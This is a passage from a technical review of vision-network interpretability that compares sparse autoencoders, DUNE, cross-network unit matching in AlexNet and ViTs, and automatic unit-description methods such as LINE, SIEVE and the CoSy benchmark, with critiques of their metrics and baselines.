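Any way of dividing up the weights would preserve accuracy, so the unchanged accuracy is not evidence that the subunits mean anything. Their coherence is better evidence, since dividing the weights at random produced much less coherent subunits. DUNE also did well on a supervised ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-21k. Three vision-language models chose the more coherent image grid from each pair. DUNE's subunits won 79.1% of their comparisons, TopK features 55.4% and the original coordinates 39.8%. This agrees with the human ratings that SAE features are easier to interpret than residual coordinates, although the judges here were models.

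DUNE also has drawbacks. It treats every coordinate separately, so many subunits may represent the same concept. Most subunits are active to some degree on every token, some with negative values, whereas an SAE represents each token with only a few active features. Because DUNE assigns whole neurons' weights to subunits, it can't divide a feed-forward neuron that responds to both dogs and violins.

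### Features that change between training runs

Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different starting weights can learn different features. If they do, it is unclear whether a feature belongs to the ViT or to one run of the SAE.

The last column of the table measures this. Bağcı and colleagues trained each SAE three times on the same data, matched the features of every two runs to make the pairs as similar as possible, and averaged the pairs' cosine similarity. A basic SAE without the TopK rule scored 13.3%. Archetypal SAE, which Fel, Lubana and colleagues designed in 2025 to make features more stable, scored higher than the ordinary TopK version but reconstructed the activations less accurately. DUNE's 91.7% is not quite comparable, because DUNE has no random starting weights to vary.

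An average of 81.2% could mean that every feature shifts a little between runs, or that about four fifths reappear unchanged and the rest are new. In the second case, some labelled features would be artifacts of a single run. The figures also come from one layer of DINOv2 and may not hold for a supervised ViT.

An unstable feature can still be meaningful. An SAE with a limited number of features might divide dogs by breed in one run and by pose in the next, and both divisions could reflect something the ViT represents. It is also somewhat reassuring that *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* reports curve and position detectors in separately trained SAEs for all three models. Claims about kinds of feature are therefore safer than claims about individual features. "Feature 5 in layer 0" identifies a corner detector only in one SAE, just as channel 151 identifies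 a face detector only in one copy of AlexNet.

### SAEs and AlexNet

None of these studies trained an SAE on AlexNet. The closest study, published by Liv Gorton in 2024 and cited in the residual replacement paper, applied SAEs to the early layers of InceptionV1. An SAE for AlexNet could take the 256 conv5 activations at each image position as its input, just as an SAE for a ViT takes the 768 coordinates of a token.

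An SAE might help less in AlexNet than in a ViT, because the comparisons above were with residual coordinates, and AlexNet's channels are already easier to label than random directions. But most ImageNet and Broden concepts in AlexNet are spread over several channels, which is what SAEs are designed for. DUNE currently handles only fully connected layers and convolutions with 1 × 1 filters, so in AlexNet it could split units in fc6, fc7 and fc8 but not the channels of conv5.

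## Which units recur across networks, and which networks have readable units

Conv5 channel 151 detects faces in one trained copy of AlexNet. In a separately trained copy, channel 151 will detect something else, but another channel may detect faces. Unit labels describe AlexNet in general, rather than one training run, only if units with the same functions appear in every copy.

### Four AlexNets

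In *Convergent Learning* (2015), Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four AlexNets on ImageNet, changing only the random starting weights. They left out the split between two GPUs so that any grouping of units would come from training. All four networks reached 58.7% to 58.8% accuracy.

They ran ImageNet's validation images through the networks and recorded the activation of every channel at every position. Then they calculated the correlation between each channel in one network and every channel in the same layer of another. The correlation is 1 if two channels always rise and fall together, even if one has much higher activations.

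| Layer | Channels | Channels with no match above 0.5 | Channels with a match (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| conv2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
| conv3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| conv4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| conv5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

The best-matched pairs of channels in each layer were nearly identical, but most channels from conv3 onwards had no good match. The use of correlation to measure similarity does not seem to be the reason. When Li and colleagues instead used mutual information, which also picks up relationships that correlation misses, seven of the eight best conv1 pairs stayed the same.

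A correlation of 0.5 is a low threshold, since one channel then accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. But the test is strict about position, so two face detectors that respond one position apart would have a lower correlation. It also counts weak activations, so two channels could have the same top images and still fall below 0.5. The 92% for conv4 therefore doesn't mean that a person who labelled the channels of both networks by their top images would find 92% of the labels in only one network.

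Even well-matched channels can differ in how strongly they activate. A conv2 channel for horizontal lines had an average activation of 121.8 in one network, while similar channels in two others averaged about 27. An activation threshold chosen for one network may therefore be useless in another.

### The same space, divided differently

A channel with no match may still have an equivalent spread over several channels of the other network. If it equals the sum of n uncorrelated channels with equal variance, its correlation with each of them is 1/√n, which is 0.71 for two channels, 0.5 for four and 0.45 for five. With five, the channel counts as unmatched, even though adding those five channels together reproduces it.

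Li and colleagues tested for this by predicting each channel from a weighted sum of the other network's channels, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. In conv2, predictions used an average of 2.5 channels and were nearly as good as those without the penalty (an error of 0.392 versus 0.372). In conv1, predictions used an average of 4.7 channels and were clearly worse than those without the penalty (0.235 versus 0.170), but still better than any in conv2.

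Edge filters suggest one reason. A wave of any phase is a weighted sum of two waves a quarter of a cycle apart:

cos(x + ψ) = cos ψ · cos x − sin ψ · sin x

A network needs filters that cover the different phases of a vertical grating, but it makes little difference which phases they have. Two networks could therefore cover the same range of patterns with different filters. (ReLU makes the sums inexact, and Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.)

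The predictions were poor from conv3 onwards, even without a penalty. Li and colleagues could not tell whether those layers really differ between networks or the fitting had failed. The fitting was probably partly at fault, because a light penalty reduced the error in conv4 from 0.478 to 0.423. A penalty should not improve a well-fitted map unless the map had overfitted.

They also clustered the channels of two networks together, so that a group in one network could match a group of a different size in the other. In conv2, four channels in one network and three in the other responded to green objects. Such differences in group size explain some failures of one-to-one matching. If one network has six face filters and the other has five, one of the six is left unmatched or paired with an unrelated filter.

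Li and colleagues concluded that the networks share small groups of directions but not always the individual units within them. It is therefore safer to say that AlexNet has channels for green objects than to say how many it has.

### Rosetta Neurons

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026), in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, looked for shared units in networks with different designs and training tasks. They call these units Rosetta Neurons, a term from a 2023 paper by Dravid and others. Two neurons in different networks form a Rosetta pair if each is the other's nearest neighbour, meaning that each has its highest correlation with the other. The following invented correlations show how the rule works for neurons A1 to A3 in one network and B1 and B2 in another:

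| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| A2 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| A3 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

A1 pairs with B1, and A3 pairs with B2. A2 has no partner because B1 correlates more strongly with A1. If the rule were instead a correlation cut-off of 0.5, A2 would have a match and A3 would not. A Rosetta pair therefore may not be a close match, and some pairs could arise by chance. To check for chance pairs, Dravid and colleagues applied the rule to untrained networks and found very few pairs.

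Dravid and colleagues compared the feed-forward neurons of each ViT with those of an image generator of similar size. The ViTs came from three families, OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio (which learns by filling in missing parts of images), and none was an ImageNet classifier. The generator produced 50,000 images of ImageNet's categories, and the ViT processed the same images. The researchers put both networks' activation maps on the same grid to compare them patch by patch.

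Larger networks had more Rosetta Neurons, but the number grew more slowly than the total number of neurons:

Rosetta Neurons = c × (all neurons)^α, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7

The vision models ranged from about 40,000 to 600,000 neurons, a factor of 15. With these exponents, the number of Rosetta Neurons grows by a factor of 4 to 7 over that range, while their share of all neurons falls to between 26% and 44% of its starting value. The curves fit very closely, but the DINOv2 curve is based on only three model sizes, and almost any steady increase through three points would look like a good fit. DINOv3, a later model in the same family, did not follow the pattern. Dravid and colleagues suspect the reason is the extra constraints that its training places on the intermediate layers.

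They also used a vision-language model, GPT-5.4, to assess whether each neuron's 20 most activating images shared a single visual feature. In larger networks, GPT-5.4 classified more of the Rosetta Neurons as monosemantic and fewer of the others. In a separate check, it used a neuron's top images to predict which of ten new images would activate that neuron, and it was right 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Its classifications are therefore informative, at least about strong activations.

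### Why shared neurons might become rarer and cleaner

Dravid and colleagues explain both trends with a model of limited space. They rank features by importance and assume that importance falls with rank r as 1/r^β. Each feature gets an isolation score s, which is high if one neuron represents it with little interference from other features. The network chooses the scores to maximise

Σ (importance of r) × log(1 + s), with the sum of all scores limited in proportion to the number of neurons

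The logarithm means that a cleaner signal helps less the cleaner it already is. The best solution is

s = (r₀/r)^β − 1

for features ranked above r₀, and zero for the rest, which stay mixed together. For β = 2, the scores look like this:

| Rank of the feature | Score when r₀ = 10 | Score when r₀ = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 399 |
| 5 | 3 | 15 |
| 10 | 0 | 3 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 |

Raising r₀ from 10 to 20 takes a little over four times as many neurons. If a feature needs a score of at least 3 to be recognisable in another network, the smaller network has five recognisable features and the larger has ten. The original five also become cleaner.

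In this model α is about 1/β, so the measured exponents correspond to a β between 1.4 and 2. The model could have fitted any exponent below 1, so the growth curve is weak evidence for it. The widening gap between shared neurons and the rest is better evidence, because the matching rule does not require the gap to grow with size. For a single ViT-B/16 classifier, this implies at most that a neuron with a counterpart in another network is a better candidate for a simple label than one without, and only if classifiers behave like the networks studied.

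### Asking people to predict units

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how readable units are in nine networks. They used Borowski and colleagues' task, in which people study reference images and then pick which of two new photographs excites a unit more. They tested 84 randomly chosen units per network, with 30 people for each unit. The nine networks did not include AlexNet, and the oldest was GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). The others included ResNet-50, ConvNeXt, a ViT-B trained on ImageNet and a CLIP ViT-B.

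With photographs as reference images, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. ConvNeXt and the ViT scored lower than GoogLeNet, but most differences between networks were not statistically significant. Zimmermann and colleagues chose the number of units to detect differences of about 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed smaller ones. Units were no easier to predict in networks that were larger, more accurate or trained on more images.

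They tested units in the ViTs' feed-forward layers using only photographs. They rejected Ghiasi and colleagues' method of optimising images because it adds strong noise at each step, which they considered close to a random search for exciting images. The images became unintelligible with less noise or none. This is a reason for caution about the clear pictures of ViT neurons, though a picture that also matches a neuron's top photographs is still informative.

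In the CLIP models, later layers were clearly more readable than early ones. Trends with depth were much weaker in the same architectures trained on ImageNet.

The 80% accuracy applies only to the strongest and weakest activations. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with less extreme photographs, starting at the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy was already much lower at that level, and with optimised reference images it was close to chance. Units that were easy to predict in the original test were not reliably easy to predict in this one.

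The task also reveals little about whether a unit is polysemantic. Suppose a unit responds equally often to dogs and to violins. The chance that all nine reference images leave out the one in the new photograph is (1/2)⁹, or 0.2%, so people can pick the right photograph by noticing that it resembles one of the references. With ten unrelated concepts, the chance rises to 0.9⁹, or 39%. Units that respond to many things therefore score lower, but a unit with two concepts scores about the same as a unit with one.

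### Readable units are more likely to recur

Tests with people are expensive, so Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel developed an automatic version in 2024, the Mechanistic Interpretability Score. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, used it to test whether readable units are also the ones that recur. They compared VGG-19, ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and a small DINOv2 model on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. For each unit, they measured its readability score and its strongest correlation, positive or negative, with any unit in another network.

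The more readable units tended to have closer counterparts in all 12 comparisons, counting each pair of networks in both directions. This agrees with Dravid and colleagues' finding, although in the two ViTs Zhou and Klindt measured the coordinates of the class token rather than the feed-forward neurons. The comparisons all use the same four networks, so they are not independent. A similar test on neurons from two macaques gave weak correlations that were not statistically significant.

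Zhou and Klindt also offer a mathematical reason why some networks might have one concept per unit. Suppose two independent properties of an image, z₁ and z₂, are never negative and each have a mean and variance of 1. A unit can represent one of them or a mixture with the same variance:

| Unit | Mean | Variance | Average squared activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (z₁ + z₂)/√2 | 1.41 | 1 | 3 |
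| (z₁ − z₂)/√2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Adding properties together in a unit makes its activations larger on average. Subtracting them makes the activations smaller but produces negative values, which ReLU cannot output. If training favours small activations, a ReLU layer should end up with one property per unit. In a simulation with five properties, the score for how well single units matched single properties averaged 0.994 over ten runs with weight decay, which keeps weights small, and 0.829 without it.

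Most conv4 channels in Li and colleagues' copies of AlexNet had no match, even though the copies had ReLU and were trained with weight decay. This is consistent with the proof, which applies to the layer just before the class scores and assumes exactly as many units as properties. The proof also doesn't cover ViT class tokens, because their coordinates can be negative.

### Are ViT units more polysemantic?

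Researchers often suggest that ViT units mix more concepts than the channels of convolutional networks do. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* supports this most directly.

A 2025 paper introduces automatic measures of how clear and how polysemantic a unit's examples look to people. It reports that ViTs usually score lower on interpretability, but so do smaller and less accurate convolutional networks.

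The answer depends on the kind of unit:

| ViT unit | Finding | Compared with convolutional channels in the same test? |
|---|---|---|
| feed-forward neurons | people predicted strong activations about 80% of the time, slightly less often than for GoogLeNet | yes, by Zimmermann and colleagues |
| keys, queries and values | Ghiasi and colleagues got no recognisable optimised images | no |
| residual coordinates | raters found them harder to interpret than SAE features | no |

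The evidence suggests that feed-forward neurons in ViTs are at most slightly different in readability from units in convolutional networks, but it comes from a test that is barely sensitive to whether a unit responds to two concepts. Dravid and colleagues found that most feed-forward neurons look more polysemantic in larger ViTs, but they did not compare them with convolutional networks.

The case that units are hard to read is stronger for residual coordinates, because there is a theoretical reason to expect them to mix features and human raters have found them hard to interpret. But they differ from AlexNet's channels in two ways, since they come from a different network and have no nonlinearity acting on them, and a direct comparison can't separate the two effects. A rotated conv5 unit would be a fairer comparison because it also mixes many channels. Rotated units also lost most of their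 labels under Network Dissection.

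## How well automatic descriptions fit the units

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect choose each unit's label from a fixed list, so they cannot name a concept that isn't on the list. Later methods generate their own descriptions, and some run experiments to improve them. These descriptions need to be tested for accuracy, and the choice of test strongly affects how accurate they appear.

### From captions to experiments

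MILAN (Hernandez et al., 2022) writes a free-text caption for each unit, and it covered AlexNet as well as later networks. Hernandez and colleagues collected human descriptions of the image regions that excite units and trained a captioning network on them. Like CLIP-Dissect, MILAN favours descriptions that are much more likely for the given unit than for units in general, which keeps it from choosing broad words such as "animal" too often.

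INVERT, by Bykov and colleagues, again uses images labelled by people, but compares activations across the unit's whole range. It ranks concepts by AUC, the probability that a random image with the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. For example, if three dog images have activations of 5, 3 and 1, and four other images have 4, 2, 0 and 0, the dog image is higher in 9 of the 12 pairs. The AUC is then 0.75, compared with 0.5 for chance. INVERT can also combine concepts into logical formulas.

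In 2024, Rott Shaham and colleagues introduced MAIA, an agent in which a language model that can process images uses tools to find, generate and edit images, and chooses which experiments to run. If a photograph of a lawn mower on grass excites a unit, such an agent can edit out the mower and check whether the activation stays high.

Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026), in *LINE*, replaced the agent's free choice with a fixed loop:

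1. Measure the unit's mean activation on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Put the five best classes and five random ones on a scoreboard.
2. Ask a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to propose a new concept based on the scoreboard.
3. Generate five images of that concept with the image generator SDXL. The unit's mean activation on them is the concept's score.
4. Update the scoreboard and repeat, for ten rounds in all.
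5. Ask the language model for one broader concept that covers the best three, and score that too. The concept with the highest score becomes the label.

For one unit in a ResNet-50, the scoreboard started with classes such as "harvester" and "thresher". "Harvesting machine" scored 1.09 in the first round and "gatherer" scored 1.33 in the sixth, while the broader "farming" scored 0.52. The label was therefore "gatherer", a vague word whose score depends on the images SDXL generates for it.

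The loop is also slow. It took 381 seconds per unit for ViT-B/16, mostly to generate images. At that rate, labelling all 36,864 feed-forward neurons would take about 160 days on one graphics processor.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) present a method called SIEVE in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*. Because some units may have no clear function, SIEVE first selects those whose 99th-percentile activation is at least ten times their median. It crops each unit's top 20 images to the most active region, sorts the crops into clusters, and uses CLIP to find two phrases for each cluster. It then generates images of each phrase and discards the phrase if too few of them strongly activate the unit. For unit 162 of a ResNet-18, the top images yielded both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". Only 26% of the generated images of the first phrase strongly activated the unit, compared with 98% for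 the second.

### How a description is tested

If a description is right, new images that fit it should excite the unit. Kopf and colleagues turned this idea into a benchmark called CoSy in 2024. An image generator draws the description, and the network processes both these images and a control set of ordinary photographs. CoSy then compares the unit's activations on the two sets in two ways. One is the AUC, and the other is the mean activation difference:

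MAD = (mean on generated images − mean on controls) / standard deviation on controls

If the unit averages 0.8 on the generated images and 0.2 on the controls, with a standard deviation of 0.3, the MAD is 2.

Ji and colleagues use a stricter measure, the activation rate, which is the share of generated images that activate the unit more strongly than 99% of ordinary photographs do. A description unrelated to the unit should score about 1%, provided that generated images otherwise affect the unit as photographs do.

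### Figs and killer whales in one ViT unit

Three methods gave three different labels to unit 640 in encoder layer 10 of Torchvision's ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet-1k. The unit is one of the layer's 768 outputs, so it is a residual coordinate and not a feed-forward neuron. Zaigrajew and colleagues report these scores:

| Method | Description | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-Dissect | figs | 1.00 |
| LINE | killer whale | 0.95 |
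| INVERT | butterfly | 0.80 |

LINE also tried "fig", which came second on its scoreboard with a mean activation of 0.91, behind "killer whale" at 0.93. Both means are well above 0.72, the unit's 99th percentile on photographs.

A description can have the higher mean but the lower AUC if its images vary more. The activations below are invented, but their means match the reported ones:

| Description | Five activations | Mean | Share above 0.72 |
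|---|---|---|---|
| killer whale | 1.50, 1.30, 1.10, 0.60, 0.15 | 0.93 | 60% |
| fig | 1.05, 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.91 | 100% |

LINE would choose "killer whale" here, although "fig" would have the higher activation rate. The real AUCs are consistent with this. If every killer whale image in the benchmark had produced an activation above the 99th percentile, the AUC would have been at least 0.99, so some of those images must have activated the unit less strongly.

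Both labels may be right. The unit may be polysemantic, or it may respond to something that figs and killer whales share, such as a dark, smooth, rounded surface. Testing it on images of aubergines and black balloons would help decide between these explanations. A single label hides this uncertainty, and Zaigrajew and colleagues recommend reporting the full scoreboard.

An AUC of 0.95 also does not show that the unit responds mainly to killer whales, because the class is rare. On average, 5% of the control photographs activate the unit more than a generated killer whale does. That is 2,500 of ImageNet's 50,000 validation photographs, and the whole set contains only 50 from the killer whale class.

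### Scores by method and network

Zaigrajew and colleagues ran CoSy on 30 units per network, all from late layers. They included Describe-and-Dissect, which captions crops of a unit's top images and has a language model summarise the captions. Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the MAD in brackets.

| Network and training images | LINE | CLIP-Dissect | INVERT | Describe-and-Dissect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
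| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 0.96 (4.61) | 0.91 (3.78) | 0.83 (2.08) | 0.73 (1.79) |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.97 (5.10) | 0.87 (3.59) | 0.88 (2.53) | 0.76 (2.03) |
| ResNet-50, Places365 | 0.94 (4.19) | 0.89 (3.53) | 0.81 (1.97) | 0.74 (1.66) |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.94 (2.00) | 0.69 (0.78) | 0.76 (0.96) | 0.56 (0.27) |

LINE scores highest in every comparison, although its lead over CLIP-Dissect on Places365 is not statistically significant. However, the benchmark closely resembles LINE's own search. LINE picks the concept whose SDXL images activate the unit most, and the benchmark also uses SDXL images. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT choose their labels from photographs, without using SDXL. The choice of generator matters because replacing SDXL with another one changed LINE's label for 80% of the ResNet-50 units tested, though usually to something similar, such as "bookcase" instead of "bookshop".

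All the methods except LINE did clearly worse on the ViT. This could be because residual coordinates are harder to label than channels with a ReLU, but the difference in architecture could also explain it. LINE's score of 0.94 does not show that each ViT unit has a single meaning, because some kind of image will excite almost any direction in the network, and LINE searches for that kind of image.

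MAD values are not comparable between the two architectures. A ReLU channel that is zero for most photographs has a small standard deviation, so a strong response can lie many standard deviations above the mean. A ViT coordinate whose values are spread more evenly around its mean cannot score as high.

Ji and colleagues measured activation rates in the second-to-last layer of two convolutional networks:

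| Method | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ResNet-18, Places365 |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | 45.0% | not given |
| MILAN | 46.1% | not given |
| Describe-and-Dissect | 51.5% | 53.1% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 57.9% | 56.9% |
| SIEVE without verification | 72.9% | not given |
| SIEVE | 86.3% | 84.4% |

Even the weakest methods score far above 1%, so their descriptions carry information. SIEVE's 86.3% is high partly because it averages only the descriptions whose activation rate is at or above the mean. For example, four descriptions that score 95%, 90%, 60% and 40% have a mean of 71%, and dropping the last two raises it to 92.5% without improving any description. Any method would score higher with this step. The fairer figure is 72.9%, though even that may be higher because units without a clear preference were left out.

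Discarding poor descriptions is still useful to someone who would rather have no label than a wrong one. A comparison of methods that discard descriptions should also report how many units each leaves without one.

### Units with a known answer

Output units allow a separate check, because each has a class name that a good method should recover. Ji and colleagues measured how similar the text vector of each description was to that of the class name. On ResNet-50, CLIP-Dissect's best score was 0.794 and SIEVE's was 0.791, so SIEVE does not have the large lead here that it has in activation rate. On ViT-B/16, SIEVE was slightly ahead (0.786 against 0.765), but not on a second measure that used a different text model.

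Tests on output units also show a problem with choosing the description that excites a unit most. Zaigrajew and colleagues used LINE to label 50 of ViT-B/16's class outputs. For 18 of them, LINE chose a phrase generated by the language model, although the initial candidates included all 1,000 class names. Some of these phrases may be synonyms of the class name. Others may describe images that score higher than images of the class, just as an optimised image can excite a unit more than any photograph.

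### Early layers and AlexNet

Early units are harder to test because they respond to colours, textures and edges, while LINE starts from object names. Still, Zaigrajew and colleagues report that LINE was the only method to keep its average AUC above 0.8 in every layer of the five models they tested. CLIP-Dissect and INVERT fell below 0.8 even in the ViT's final encoder output, so their low scores are not limited to early layers.

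A high score in an early layer could also come from an object's colour, and the same ambiguity exists in late layers. For unit 589 of a ResNet-50 trained on Places365, "rapeseed" had an AUC of 0.99 and "green" had 0.94. Rapeseed fields are yellow and green, so the unit might respond to the plant, to its colours, or to any bright field. The higher AUC for "rapeseed" is evidence for the plant, but it doesn't rule out a colour that neither method had the right word for.

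Image generators are poorly suited to testing edge detectors. A prompt for "a diagonal edge" produces a picture with many other things in it, and the benchmark then averages the unit's activation over the whole map. Drawing the stimulus directly makes more sense for such units, as researchers did with artificial curves for sparse autoencoder features.

Neither LINE nor SIEVE was tested on AlexNet, so there are no comparable scores for its layers. The closest evidence is Bau and colleagues' study of an AlexNet trained on Places205, where raters accepted the automatic labels about twice as often in conv5 as in conv1. These ratings cannot be converted into an AUC.

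### A good score for a narrow description

CoSy checks whether images that fit the description excite the unit, but not whether the images that excite the unit fit the description.

Suppose a unit responds equally strongly to all dogs and to nothing else. The control set has 10,000 photographs, of which 1,000 show dogs, including 10 that show golden retrievers. The unit's top images happen to be golden retrievers, so a method describes it as "golden retriever". A generated image of a golden retriever activates the unit more strongly than all 9,000 photographs without dogs and, on average, half of those with dogs, which gives an AUC of 9,500/10,000, or 0.95. The description "dog" would get the same score, even though it covers all the photographs that excite the unit and "golden retriever" covers only 1% of them.

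Generated images make this worse because they tend to show typical examples, with the object large and clear. A unit that responds only to large, clear examples will pass, even if it fails to respond to most instances of the object in ordinary photographs.

AlexNet's Monarch butterfly unit, fc6.1199, shows that AUC can be a lenient measure even with photographs. In the earlier example, the threshold had a recall of 93% and a specificity of 89%. The AUC must therefore be at least 0.93 × 0.89 = 0.83, and is more likely around 0.9. By this measure, "Monarch butterfly" would count as a good description, although nearly all the images above that threshold show other things.

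A fuller test would sample photographs from several levels of the unit's activation and count how many fit the description at each level. La Rosa and colleagues' clustered explanations are a step towards this because they describe separate ranges of a unit's activation. Ji and colleagues object that low activations can lead to ambiguous interpretations. That may be true, but if a unit's moderate activations have no clear meaning, its description should include that fact instead of implying that the label covers them.

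### Detecting units with several meanings

A description that fits only some of a unit's images may be a sign that the unit is polysemantic. Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, tried to measure this directly in ResNet-50. For each channel, they take the 50 image patches that activate it most, turn them into CLIP vectors, and sort these into two to five clusters. They then calculate three scores:

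- **Separation (S)** is high when patches are close to their own cluster and far from the next one.
- **Class alignment (Q)** is high when the clusters match the class labels of the images the patches came from.
- **Distinctness (D)** is high when one phrase fits a cluster much better than the second-best phrase does.

Clusters can look meaningful by chance, so each score is compared with the scores from 20 randomised versions of the data. If z is the number of standard deviations by which a score exceeds the random mean, the calibrated score is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The polysemanticity index is the product of the three calibrated scores. A channel at chance level on all three gets 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, and one three standard deviations above chance on all three gets 0.86.

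The random baseline for S appears to be faulty. Gupta and Kumar randomise the data by rotating all 50 vectors together, which preserves every distance and so leaves the separation score unchanged. Apart from random variation in the clustering, every channel should get a calibrated S of 0.5, however well its patches separate. Drawing 50 random vectors from a single cloud with the same overall spread would be a better baseline, because it would show how much separation the clustering finds where there are no real clusters.

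The baseline for Q shuffles which patch belongs to which cluster, and it works as intended. But Q can still be high for a channel with a single broad meaning. For example, if a dog channel's patches fall into spaniels and huskies, the clusters match the class labels perfectly. D has a similar weakness. It never compares the clusters with each other, so two clusters that both fit "dog" can each score well.

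Late channels were easy to distinguish from the random baseline, with an AUC of about 0.99. This shows that their top patches have a structure that random data lack, but it does not show that the channels are polysemantic. Late channels also scored higher than channels in the previous stage. Part of this difference may come from the measure, since class labels and CLIP phrases suit objects better than the simpler patterns of earlier layers.

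A patch-swapping experiment gives better evidence for the clusters themselves. Inserting a patch that matched one of a channel's clusters raised the channel's activation significantly more than inserting a random or non-matching patch. The clusters therefore capture something that activates the channel, whether or not their meanings are unrelated.

### What a fair baseline should include

An AUC above 0.5 is not enough to show that a description fits a unit. Generated images differ from photographs in lighting, sharpness and composition, and a unit that responds to any of these differences will score above 0.5 for every description. A better baseline is the average score on the same unit of descriptions written for other units in its layer. If "butterfly" scores 0.80 on a unit but the labels of 100 other units average 0.78 on it, the 0.80 is almost no evidence that the unit responds to butterflies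 in particular. Describe-and-Dissect's average of 0.56 on ViT-B/16 suggests that the differences between generated images and photographs have little effect on the score of a typical ViT unit, but the effect could be large for some units.

A baseline also has to account for how many descriptions the method tried. Suppose a method tries 1,000 words with five images each, and none of the words has any connection to the unit. The chance that all five images of a given word land in the top fifth of the unit's activations is 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. The chance that this happens for at least one of the 1,000 words is 27%. Images of the same word resemble each other, so the real chance is probably higher.

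A method's scores can be checked by running the whole method, with the same number of attempts, on units that should have no special meaning. These can be rotated directions, as in Bau and colleagues' test of conv5, or the units of an untrained network. Rotated directions matter most for the ViT's residual coordinates, because in theory those coordinates should be no more readable than random directions. If LINE also reached 0.94 on random directions, its score on unit 640's layer would be due more to the search than to the units.

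A complicated method should also beat the simplest one, which labels a unit with the ImageNet class that has the highest mean activation and uses no language model or generated images. In the final encoder output of ViT-B/16, LINE's label was one of the original class names for 34 of 50 units, so its ten rounds of proposals changed the label for only about a third of them.
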